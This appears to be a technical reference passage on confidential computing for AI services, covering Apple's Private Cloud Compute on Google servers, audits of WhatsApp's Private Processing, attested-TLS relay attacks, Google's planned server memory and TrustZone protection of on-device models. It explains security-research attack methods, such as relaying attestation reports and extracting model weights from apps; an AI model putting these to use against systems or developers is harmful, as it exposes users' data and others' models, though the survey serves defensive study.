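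Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 by checking file paths properly, and the record appeared on 18 May 2026. Apple paid Sentry's founder $150,000 for the vulnerability (Amir, 2026). That is the maximum reward listed in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) for reaching a user's request data or other sensitive information from a privileged network position. Apple apparently took the flaw more seriously than its medium score suggests.

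This was a software error, not a chip failure. A phone that checked the measurement of `darwin-init` would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the version Apple had approved. Apple could fix it with a new release, but Intel cannot do the same for the missing freshness protection that DDRop exploits.

### What the auditor examined

Apple also hired the accounting firm EY to examine how it prepares PCC servers. EY's SOC 3 report, a general summary of an audit of a company's controls, is dated 25 June 2026. EY concluded that Apple's controls over server preparation were effective enough from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026 to give "reasonable assurance" that the company had met its commitments.

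Provisioning gives a node the certificate that the phone checks in step 3. Apple checks that the hardware is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it since it left the factory. Each node must pass five checks, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part before an offline system issues the certificate. Apple's 2024 announcement adds that the company takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and that an outside observer monitors the later checks.

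EY gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. A clean audit is therefore not evidence that the inference software deletes prompts or that Apple doesn't train on them.

EY's audit also did not cover physical security controls at some sites, where Apple relies on Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, companies that rent out data-centre space. Apple reviews the companies' own audit reports once a year. Other companies were therefore already guarding some of the buildings that housed Apple's own servers before the Google deployment, so Apple's statement that the deployment brought PCC to third-party data centres "for the first time" needs qualifying.

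The audit provides no evidence about Google's servers, because it describes Apple's own chip and its software as the trusted computing base, and the audit period ended more than a month before Apple announced the extension.

### Moving to Google's machines

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the move to Google's servers on 8 June 2026. Apple and Google had jointly built new models using the technology behind Google's Gemini, and Apple wanted Nvidia GPUs for the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools. In InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu calls the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". He is probably right about the motive, but the design can still be good.

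The new servers combine TDX-enabled Intel processors with Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Google's Titan chip adds a further root of trust, which protects the machine's start-up. Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

Apple does not consider this combination sufficient. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports a talk in which Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, ranked cloud AI services on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 0 services rely on policies, and Level 1 services run inference in a sealed environment that outsiders can audit. Level 2 adds public transparency, anonymous requests and non-targetability. Level 3 adds defences against supply-chain tampering and against side-channel attacks, which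 infer secrets from signals such as timing or memory access patterns. Apple's own service ranks highest, but Apple also drew up the scale.

### Including the host

Confidential computing usually leaves the host out of the trusted computing base, but Apple includes it. Everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the inference program must meet Apple's rules on transparency and privileged access. Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host software so outsiders can inspect it.

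This mainly defends against attacks by a host on its own virtual machines. In TDXRay, for example, the host reconstructed prompts by watching which parts of a table a protected program used. A host running only approved software would have no program that could do this. The measure should also obstruct DDRop, because its attacker needs control of the host's software as well as physical access to the machine.

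The disadvantage is that more code now has to be free of serious flaws. An attacker who exploits a mistake in the approved host software after start-up regains the host's powers, and an attestation based on start-up measurements would still look correct. Apple's `darwin-init` shows how such a mistake can get through review.

### The ledger and the second signature

Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. Someone with the Intel key stolen in the TEE.fail attack can make a server in a garage look genuine, but that server would not be in the ledger. The ledger also makes it harder to swap a server for a modified one without leaving a record.

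The ledger is less useful against an interposer, a board added to a server that is already listed, because an interposer has no identity key and so cannot appear in the ledger as a new device. InfoQ writes that Apple tracks every physical component independently of Google, but Apple's announcement makes a narrower claim. It doesn't specify who inspects the machines, what each entry records, or whether Google's servers go through the same imaging and sealing as Apple's own.

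Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would therefore also need a valid signature from another company's hardware. The two signatures have to be tied to the same machine, because Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check by borrowing a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer.

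InfoQ concludes that compromising one vendor is not enough to break the verification chain. This may be true of forged evidence, but an attacker who reads the memory of a genuine server doesn't need to forge anything. For a component that relies on Intel and Google's Titan, one of the two "independent" vendors would also be the company that users need protection from, so a dishonest Google would have to defeat only Intel. Apple has not said which vendors vouch for which components.

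### Containing a break-in

Apple's three other measures assume that an attacker might get into the inference software. Each request's incoming network data goes first to a separate process that interprets it, so a malicious request that takes over that process does not immediately reach anyone else's data. PCC also restarts the shared inference software after a short time, so an intruder who gets into it loses access unless they can break in again.

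The intruder on NEAR AI's inference server would have had less time under this arrangement. How much less depends on the interval between restarts, which Apple's announcement doesn't give. If the software handled 200 requests a minute and restarted every ten minutes, an intruder could still read up to 2,000 requests before a restart, then use the same flaw again until Apple fixed it.

PCC keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no input from outside. This prevents an intruder in the inference software from simply copying a private key and using it elsewhere to decrypt recorded requests. The separation can't hide the prompts that the model is processing, because the inference software has to read them. The separate virtual machine also depends on Intel's memory encryption, so an interposer remains a threat to the keys.

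### If a government orders Google to help

Sandhu asks what would happen if a government gave Google a demand that Apple would have fought in court. Google's administrators have no ordinary way to read the prompts, so to comply, the company would have to attack its own servers, for example by installing interposers. InfoQ's claim of "cryptographic proof" that no operator can access the data is too strong, because the servers are vulnerable to such attacks.

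Non-targetability would still help. If Google compromised one server, it could obtain the requests that happened to arrive there, but it could not direct a suspect's requests to that server without also defeating the system that hides who sent them. To be confident of catching one person's prompts, it would need to compromise a large part of the fleet. Non-targetability is probably PCC's most valuable addition to ordinary confidential computing, because it limits the damage even after the hardware protections have failed. It protects much less against a government that wants a random sample of everyone's requests.

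### Evidence that Apple has promised

In June Apple said it would publish all the binaries (compiled programs) for PCC on Google Cloud. It also promised research tools, access to live nodes in a research mode, and an updated security guide "later this year". By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any had appeared for the Google version.

ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates a large reorganisation of the guide to 7 July. The new contents list has chapters on agents, image generation and home security video, but none that names Google Cloud. Apple made a small change on 14 August. That version was still current on 21 October, the date of the last capture listed in ConductAtlas' *apple private cloud compute security guide*.

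Apple still has a few weeks to meet its deadline for the guide. It is less clear whether it has missed the one for the binaries. If the 90-day limit ran from the June announcement, it expired on 6 September. But Apple described the summer as a preview period, in which the service would gradually move towards "the complete set of protections", so it may be counting from a later date. It did not say which protections were missing at the start, and has not publicly confirmed that all of them are now in place.

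Selmanaj found the flaw in `darwin-init` because he could run Apple's software on his own computer and read part of its source. Until Apple releases the equivalent for Google Cloud, independent researchers can't search that version for similar mistakes in the same way.

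## WhatsApp's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute

Meta and Google each run a service that resembles Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Meta's Private Processing handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Google's Private AI Compute handles them from Pixel phones. In both, the phone relies on attestation as evidence that the company can't read the data on its servers. Meta's difficulty is tying the attestation to the connection that carries the messages. Google's difficulty is that its service has so far discarded every request but will soon store information about its users.

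### From a WhatsApp chat to a protected server

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers deliver them without being able to read them. A model has to read messages to summarise them, and the larger models don't fit on a phone. In April 2025, Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* announced a system that would let a model read messages without exposing them to Meta. The first uses were summaries and writing suggestions. According to *The Day the Provider*, Meta later extended the system to users' chats with Meta AI.

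Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper that the company last revised on 20 October 2026, describes the path of a request:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, much like the one in Apple's service.
2. The phone fetches Meta's public keys from another company, Fastly. If Meta handed out the keys itself, it could give one person a unique key and recognise their requests by it.
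3. The phone encrypts the request and sends it through Fastly's relay, which removes the phone's internet address. Fastly can see the address but not the request.
4. Meta's gateway removes the outer layer of encryption, checks the credential and picks a confidential virtual machine. It can't open the inner layer.
5. The virtual machine sends the phone an attestation report. The phone compares the measurements with a public log at Cloudflare, and the two set up an encrypted connection.
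6. The phone sends the messages. A program called the orchestrator passes them to models in other confidential virtual machines, after checking those machines' attestations, and returns the summary.

The servers combine Nvidia H100 GPUs with AMD processors that use SEV-SNP. Meta states that the H100's high-bandwidth memory is unencrypted, which supports the researchers who had disputed the *OpenPcc* paper on this point.

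Meta's public log gives weaker evidence than Apple's. Meta describes it as a simple third-party log without the cryptographic structure that would expose a deleted entry, so users depend on Cloudflare, which maintains the log, to keep it honestly. Meta releases its programs to "eligible researchers" and keeps the models and their standing instructions private.

Some information also leaves the protected path by design. Once the gateway has picked a machine, some features send later traffic directly over Meta's network, which may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. When a model searches the web, it writes a query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and doesn't attach the user's identity. Still, the queries for one prompt can total 500 characters, which is enough to reveal a diagnosis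 and a home town. Users can see the queries afterwards and turn searching off.

### What two audits found

Meta hired two security companies, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to examine the system before launch. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC spent 115 person-days on the summary service. NCC judged the service's privacy protection strong but warned of critical dependencies. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings from NCC and 28 from Trail of Bits.

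Eight of Trail of Bits' findings were high severity. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains the most instructive ones, three of which let a tampered or outdated machine pass as a sound one.

The first involved a settings file that the virtual machine loaded after the hardware had taken its measurement. A Meta insider could have added a line using `LD_PRELOAD`, a Linux setting that makes a program load extra code when it starts. That code could have logged every message while the attestation still looked correct. Meta now restricts which characters the settings may contain and rejects dangerous settings such as `LD_PRELOAD`.

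The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have listed a fake device in them, and the operating system would have let that device read the virtual machine's memory. Meta wrote a new boot loader that checks the tables.

Another flaw was in how the phone checked whether the server's firmware had security updates. The phone trusted the version the firmware reported, so an attacker who had compromised old firmware could make it report a newer version. The phone now reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD.

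The fourth finding was that a phone could not tell whether an attestation report was fresh (newly generated), because the report included nothing from the phone's request. An attacker who broke into one machine once could save its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and show the same report to every phone that connected. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the phone in each report, as in the exchange between a model's owner and a remote machine at the start of this reference.

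Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It left eight open, all low-severity or informational, and gave its reasons for each. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were in Meta's implementation, not in the idea of a TEE. That conclusion is fair, but other companies have to get the same details right, and few publish audits this thorough.

### How a phone can check one machine and talk to another

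The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues found that it doesn't stop the attacker from passing along a new report while the phone waits.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the client sends a random number and its half of a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The server answers with the other half, which gives them a shared secret. The server then sends a certificate containing its public key and signs the handshake with the matching private key. Finally, both sides compute the keys that will encrypt their messages.

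On an ordinary website, a certificate authority certifies that the public key belongs to the site. Attested TLS relies instead on an attestation report from the server's hardware. WhatsApp's virtual machine generates its own certificate and includes the report in it. This is called intra-handshake attestation because the report arrives before the handshake ends.

Suppose that the report contains only the phone's random number, and that an attacker controls a point on the route between the phone and the machine. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, describe a relay attack that works as follows:

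1. The phone sends the random number 4821 (real ones are far longer), and the attacker answers in place of the machine.
2. The attacker opens a second connection, to a genuine machine, and sends it 4821 too.
3. The genuine machine puts 4821 in its report, signs the report and returns it.
4. The attacker hands the report to the phone. The signature is AMD's, the measurements are in the log and the number is 4821, so every check passes.
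5. The phone encrypts its messages with the key that it shares with the attacker. The attacker reads them, encrypts them again for the genuine machine, and sends back that machine's summary.

The user gets a correct summary and has no reason to suspect an attack. The attacker can do this without a stolen key, but must be on the network path. Meta's gateway is on that path because it forwards the handshake to the virtual machine. The attacker could therefore be Meta itself or an intruder in its network, and Private Processing is supposed to keep both out.

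The attack becomes harder if the report also contains a hash of the machine's public key, because in step 4 the attacker has to sign the handshake with the matching private key, which is inside the genuine machine. An attacker who has stolen that key can still complete all five steps, because the genuine machine will put a new random number in a report for anyone who asks.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to steal the key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that the protected software doesn't leak it, so a thief would need a physical attack, such as one using an interposer. Sardar and his colleagues point out that a software flaw could expose the key more easily, or that an operator could have created it elsewhere and loaded it into the machine, leaving a copy outside. The intruder who ran code on NEAR AI's inference server got in through a software flaw, which shows how *TEE Anchor*'s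 assumption can fail.

A related weakness, called diversion, doesn't require a forwarded report. According to slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM (2026), the client has no proof of which organisation it has reached without an ordinary certificate, and the measurement doesn't cover the server's name. An attacker could send the client to a machine that runs the approved program in a different data centre. If the attacker has fitted that machine with an interposer, the client would see a valid attestation and send its data to the wrong machine.

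### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Sardar's group used ProVerif, a program that takes a mathematical description of a protocol and searches for sequences of messages that break a stated rule. The rule here was

*if Client(ev, x) and Server(ev, y), then x = y*

In words, if a client accepts the evidence *ev* on a connection with key *x*, and the server issued that evidence on a connection with key *y*, then *x* and *y* must be the same. In the relay attack they differ, because the phone shares one key with the attacker and the attacker shares another with the genuine machine.

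The group tested the rule for three secrets that TLS creates in turn: the shared secret, the key that protects the rest of the handshake, and the key that protects the messages. A method that passes for a later secret also passes for the earlier ones. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) give the results for seven methods of binding a report to a connection, plus one of their own, in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. The "early exporter" in the table is a value that both ends compute from the client's opening message.

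| What the report contains | Used by | Shared secret | Handshake key | Message key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta, according to the researchers | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Separate attestation nonce (a number used once) | – | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Early exporter | – | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Server's public key | – | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Nonce and early exporter | – | Passes | Fails | Fails |
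| Nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, the Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Nonce, public key and early exporter | A withdrawn internet standard draft | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The researchers' own method | – | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The last column is the one that matters for a user, because the message key encrypts the private data. It is also the hardest to satisfy. TLS computes the message key from the whole handshake up to the server's closing message, but the report travels in the certificate, which comes earlier, so the message key doesn't exist yet when the hardware signs the report. The researchers think it may be impossible for any intra-handshake method to pass this test without extra assumptions.

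The analysis covers connections in which only the server proves its identity, as is usual on the web. It shows that an attack is possible under the stated conditions, but not how often an attacker could meet them. Sardar and his colleagues collected no data from real systems and have not released their attack code.

### Whether WhatsApp is vulnerable

CVE-2026-33697 covers the relay flaw and has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The researchers list Meta's service among the products it affects. The official record is narrower. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* names only Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' data, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. Its makers and those of similar products have mostly accepted the finding:

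| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in December 2025, and published two further advisories of critical severity in August 2026 |
| Contrast, by Edgeless Systems | Published its own advisory on 29 July 2026, rated 7.4 |
| The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype | Declared vulnerable on 17 July and archived on 22 July |
| Privasys's versions of two TLS libraries | Accepted in July that the CVE applies, and moved to attestation after the handshake in September |
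| Meta's Private Processing | No public reply to the finding by early December |

The researchers place Meta in the first row of their results, where the report contains only the phone's random number. But Meta's revised white paper, which doesn't mention the research, says that the report also contains a hash of the virtual machine's public key, and that the phone checks this hash. If the service works as described, an attacker who forwards a report also needs the private key.

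Meta lists theft of that key as a threat and offers the random number as its defence. The number prevents replay attacks, but not the relay attacks that a stolen key makes possible. According to the same paper, the virtual machine also creates a new key pair for every request, which is a better defence. An attacker cannot reuse a key stolen from an earlier request and has to extract each new one while a phone is still waiting for the handshake to finish. Someone with that much access to the machine could probably read the messages there directly. WhatsApp therefore looks less exposed than a service that keeps one key for months, but the binding still fails if a key leaks before the handshake finishes.

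Since the audit, Meta has also published a list of the processors it authorises. The list excludes servers that don't belong to Meta, but it doesn't prevent a relay attack, in which the attestation report comes from one of Meta's own machines.

Sardar and his colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on the hardware, such as 5.9 for Fabricked, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They also list TEE.fail, which has no score because AMD and Intel treat physical attacks as out of scope. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines that called confidential computing's core trust mechanism broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, but its distinction is correct, so software updates can fix the problem.

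### The standards group has not settled on a fix

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has a working group called SEAT to standardise attested TLS. The group's charter rules out changes to the existing TLS messages and calls for formal analysis alongside the design. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) reports that an IETF area director requested the exhaustive study of intra-handshake methods.

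SEAT has no single response to the results. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn on 23 July 2026. A successor, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), was still under discussion that month. It keeps attestation in the handshake, changes what the report contains and adds a way to attest again later. Sardar and his colleagues say it remains vulnerable to relay attacks because the report still isn't derived from a secret the two ends share.

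They favour a competing draft, which Sardar helped to write, that moves attestation to after the handshake. Once the client and server have set up the connection, each computes a value from the connection's keys, and the server's report must contain that value. A relay involves two connections, so it produces two values. If the phone computes 17 and the genuine machine computes 52, the machine's report contains 52 and the phone rejects it. Stealing the machine's TLS key no longer helps, because it doesn't make the two values equal.

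Sardar's group believes that this method protects the message key, but has published stronger evidence against its rivals than in its favour. Trail of Bits, which has no stake in either draft, recommends the same approach. At a SEAT meeting in November 2025 (minutes in IETF's *SEAT*), Paul Wouters raised the main practical worry, which is how to prevent an app from using the connection before the attestation has passed. A failed check during the handshake prevents the connection, but if attestation comes afterwards, a programmer's mistake could let the app send the messages first.

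Other researchers have tried to avoid changing the applications. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the machine attest that its half of the Diffie–Hellman exchange was created inside the protected environment, and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds. An attacker in the middle would have to use a different half, which the machine would not attest. *TEE Anchor* instead has an organisation prove that a machine belongs to it and is in a place where physical attacks are infeasible. This might suit a hospital that trusts its cloud provider, but it would do little for WhatsApp's users, because the organisation proving this would be Meta.

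### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on data from Pixel phones. At launch, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service helped the Magic Cue feature offer more timely suggestions based on what the user is doing, and let the Recorder app summarise transcripts in more languages.

In Google's Private AI Compute, the phone uses attestation to check AMD servers running SEV-SNP before connecting to them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (The Hacker News, 2025) lists further protections, including a ban on remote logins to the TPU platform, third-party relays that hide users' IP addresses, and anonymous tokens in place of account names.

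SiliconANGLE concludes that Google "has no way of viewing users' data", but it overlooks attacks on SEV-SNP such as Mior. Google also designs the TPUs and runs the service, which raises the same issue as the Titan chips in the Google servers that Apple uses.

NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute between April and September 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), the review covered the overall architecture, the library that sets up encrypted sessions, and the relay that hides addresses. NCC found that the design met Google's privacy and security guidelines, but that the timing of traffic through the relay could unmask users under certain conditions. If one person's request enters the relay and a request of the same size leaves it a few milliseconds later, an observer of both sides can guess that they belong together. Google rated the risk as low because many people use the relay at once, which makes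 the match harder. This rating is reasonable at busy times, but less so late at night or for a feature that few people use.

### A memory that only the user's devices can unlock

All of this is running, and the service has so far been stateless. In September 2026 Google announced plans to add a lasting memory on its servers. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how someone might look at assembly instructions through smart glasses and later bring them up on a laptop. Google presents this as a possible use of the design, not as a product. The company has published an updated technical description, a public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit.

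In the planned design, each user has a separate encrypted database in Google's cloud, and only the user's devices hold the keys. When a model needs data from the database, the device opens an encrypted channel to a protected environment on the server. The software there decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, saves anything new and encrypts the database again.

This protects the data well while it is in storage. A thief who copied every database from Google's storage would get nothing readable, and neither would a government that ordered Google to hand over the files. With most cloud storage, the provider has the keys and could give the government readable files.

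The risk is higher during a request. Suppose a person makes 20 requests a day and an intruder controls the protected environment for ten minutes. The intruder would probably catch at most one of that person's requests, which is all a stateless service would expose. But if the assistant has built up a memory over a year, that one request could expose what it kept from 7,300 requests. The loss would be smaller if the software decrypted only the entries that a request needs. Restarting the software often, as Apple does, would help less than it does with a stateless service, because the intruder needs only one request from each person.

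If the key itself enters the protected environment, someone who extracts it there could also decrypt any copy of the database encrypted with it, including one stolen months earlier. Changing the keys regularly would limit this to copies made since the last change.

A lasting memory also makes it harder to keep users anonymous. A stateless server can process two requests without linking them to the same person, but a server with a memory has to find that person's database each time. Even if the database is labelled with a random number instead of a name, the number links all of its owner's requests, unless Google also hides which database each request opens. An attacker who learned one person's number could wait for it to appear and pick out that person's requests, which Apple's non-targetability requirement is meant to prevent.

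WhatsApp instead keeps the conversation history on the phone, which sends it again with each new message, so the server doesn't need to store it. An intruder who captures a request still gets the history sent with it, but the server has no database that the intruder could steal or use to link requests. Uploading the history every time becomes impractical for years of notes, photographs and recordings.

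Google's design also makes the user's devices more valuable to a thief. If the phone, the glasses and the laptop can all unlock the memory, the memory is only as secure as the least secure of them. A user who loses all three loses the memory too, unless the key can be recovered, and any recovery method gives an attacker another way in.

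## Models stored on phones and personal computers

Google's planned memory will keep its keys on users' phones and laptops. Many apps already store a whole AI model on these devices and send only the harder requests, if any, to a cloud service such as Apple's. The model's developer has no control over the device. The user can take it apart, replace its operating system or copy its memory, and malware that has taken over the operating system can do much of the same.

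Users want to keep their messages and photos from other apps and malware, while developers want to keep their models' weights from users. These aims can conflict, because a sealed part of the phone that hides the weights from the phone's owner also hides what the software does with the owner's messages. They can also support each other, because a developer that can keep its best model secret on a phone has less reason to run it in the cloud, where users would have to send their prompts.

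### How often outsiders can extract a model

Stealing a model from an app can be very simple. Anyone can unpack an Android app and look for files with endings that AI software uses, such as `.tflite`. If the developer has encrypted the model, a thief can run the app, wait for it to decrypt the model, and copy the model from memory. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider this practical because thieves can do it on their own phones.

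*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2019 to 2025, reports that researchers extracted about 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Searching the app package succeeded about 49% of the time. Copying models from memory, or inferring them from signals such as power use, often failed on real apps. But one automated tool, DeMistify, reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 apps, or 83%.

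An older study by Sun and colleagues, summarised in *NeuroDeX* (2025), found that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models. Attackers could extract models from 66% of the apps that did, so about 80% of all the apps were exposed. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, but a 2025 test suggests that protection has not improved much. According to Huang and colleagues, a tool called THEMIS made writable copies of the models in 327 of 403 AI apps from Google Play (81%) and added a hidden ownership mark to each. THEMIS is meant to help developers prove theft, but a thief could use the same access to take the models.

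Most of this research covers small models, typically image classifiers. Language models are much larger, but the phone still has to decrypt their weights before using them.

Some developers disguise a model instead of encrypting it, for example by scrambling its structure. Huang and colleagues report that one such method, DynaMO, cut the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but used 28.1% more memory. Disguises are inherently limited because the app must still compute the original model's answers, and an attacker can watch it do so.

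### TrustZone's two worlds

Arm's TrustZone, a TEE found in many phones, splits the system into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small separate operating system and a few trusted programs. The hardware stops the normal world from reading the secure world's memory, even if malware controls Android.

A model inside the secure world would therefore be safe from both malware and a curious user with ordinary tools. But the secure world was designed for small programs. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of 32 MB for OP-TEE, a widely used secure operating system. Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, needs about 8 GB even when compressed, or about 250 times that limit.

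In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain why the limit is hard to raise. TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken block. A phone could reserve 8 GB when it starts, but phones have at most 24 GB, so the user's other apps would permanently lose at least a third of the memory. If the phone instead reserves the memory only when someone asks a question, Android first has to move other data out of the way, and then the phone has to load and decrypt the weights. On the researchers' test board, this work added 11.6 seconds.

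Using the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip that speeds up AI, is another obstacle. The NPU usually belongs to the normal world, where camera and photo apps use it. Without it, the secure world took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a step the NPU does 12.5 times as fast. But the NPU's driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and if it ran in the secure world, a flaw in any line could endanger everything else there.

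TrustZone also does not encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against someone who opens the phone and reads the memory chips.

### Hiding only some of the layers

Researchers first tried to fit models into TrustZone by protecting only part of them. A neural network processes its input in layers, each passing its results to the next. DarkneTZ, from 2020, runs the most sensitive layers, typically the last ones, in the secure world and the rest outside it.

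This works badly when the attacker knows where the model came from. Developers often take a free public model and adjust it with their own data, so the private model still resembles the public one. Suppose that an app sorts photos of skin marks into "harmless" and "see a doctor". Its early layers turn each photo into two numbers, *a* and *b*. The last layer, which is hidden, computes

*score = 2.9a − b*

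and the app recommends a doctor if the score is above zero. The attacker doesn't know the 2.9, but the public model has a 3 in the same place, so they start with *3a − b*. For a photo with *a* = 10 and *b* = 20, both formulas recommend a doctor. They disagree only when *b* is between 2.9 and 3 times *a*, which is rare.

The attacker can then improve the guess. They find a photo with *a* = 10 and *b* = 29.5, for which their formula gives 0.5, which would mean recommending a doctor. The app shows "harmless", so the hidden number must be below 2.95. A few more photos would narrow it down further. If the whole model were hidden, the attacker could not calculate *a* and *b*, and would have to work out how the model turns a photo into those numbers from the app's answers alone.

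Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of attack on real networks in *No Privacy Left Outside*. The attacker copies the exposed layers, fills the gaps with weights from a public model, and trains the combined model on the protected model's outputs. This takes fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples. The table shows the accuracy of the stolen copy of ResNet18, an image model, on pictures of ten kinds of object, where random guessing would score 10%.

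| Part hidden in the TEE | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% |
| First four layers | 93.94% |
| A random 20% of the layers | 92.61% |
| Non-linear layers, with the others disguised | 91.58% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | 89.92% |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.55% |
| Separately trained private parts (TEESlice) | 31.40% |
| Everything | 19.88% |

Hiding the last layer gave only 11% of the protection that hiding the whole model did. Hiding more layers helps, but a developer can't easily tell how many are enough. To match full protection for AlexNet, another image model, the researchers had to hide the entire network with two data sets, but only 39% of the computation with two others.

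They trace the problem to developers training the whole model on private data before dividing it, which leaves private information in every layer. Their alternative, TEESlice, divides the model first. It leaves a public model unchanged outside the TEE and trains small additional parts, called slices, on the private data. Only the slices and a few simple operations need to run inside the TEE.

Zhang and colleagues say that TEESlice is as secure as hiding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the computation inside the TEE that older methods would need. The results fall slightly short of equal security. Over 12 tests, copies stolen from TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies of a fully hidden model, compared with 3.76 to 4.28 times for the five older methods.

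*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to language models using LoRA, a common way of adapting a large model by training a small set of extra weights. This suits a company that has adapted someone else's public model. It doesn't help a company that has trained its own model from scratch, because none of the weights are public, so none can safely be left outside the trusted execution environment.

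Public models can also help an attacker recover weights that are kept outside the TEE in disguised form. Suppose a developer hides the pair of weights (3, 4) by multiplying it by five. The result, (15, 20), looks different but points in the same direction, so an attacker can match it to a public model's (3.1, 3.9). Huang and colleagues describe ArrowMatch, which recovers disguised language-model weights by comparing directions. They also offer a defence that randomises the directions, but it adds 46% to the running time of the undisguised version.

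### Whole language models in TrustZone

TZ-LLM avoids these problems by keeping the entire model in the secure world. A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so while the NPU works on one layer, the processor can free memory for the next layers, load them and decrypt them. Afterwards the secure world gives back the memory of the last layers first, so the memory it still holds is always one unbroken block.

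Wang, Shi and colleagues split the NPU driver in two. A part of about 1,000 lines in the secure world starts each protected job and collects the result. The larger part, in the normal world, still schedules jobs and manages power but never has access to the weights.

The protected system was tested with four language models of 1.0 to 7.9 GB on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a computer board with 16 GB of memory and a Rockchip processor. It took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first word of an answer than an unprotected system that also loads its weights from storage for each request. It produced later words 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

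The comparison is fair for a phone that is short of memory, but less so for one that can keep the model loaded. TZ-LLM took up to 8.5 times as long to start answering short prompts as an unprotected model already in memory. Keeping some of the layers in secure memory between requests reduces the delay. Loading the model also lowers other apps' benchmark scores by up to 6.7%.

Another approach puts a small hypervisor underneath Android and runs the model in a separate virtual machine that Android can't read. ASGARD, one of the designs in the survey by Huang and colleagues, does this and also gives the protected machine direct access to the phone's AI chips. The hypervisor can protect memory in small pages, so the phone doesn't need one large block. But every app then has to go through an extra set of page tables to reach memory, which adds overhead for as long as the protection is on, even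 if nobody is using the model. Wang, Shi and colleagues measured this overhead on their board at 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, and chose a different design because of it.

### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Mordaunt (2026), writing for the Arm software organisation Linaro, explains that the two worlds of Arm's TrustZone did not suit cloud customers, who need protected environments that they own and that a server can create and destroy thousands of times. Arm's newer processor designs therefore include the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which adds confidential virtual machines called realms. According to Arm, the hypervisor can still manage a realm's resources but cannot access them.

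Realms would also suit phones. The hardware protects a realm's memory page by page, without TrustZone's limit of eight blocks. Programs in the secure world can't read that memory, so a flaw in one of them would not expose the model. A realm can also produce an attestation report, which lets a developer check the realm before sending it the model's weights.

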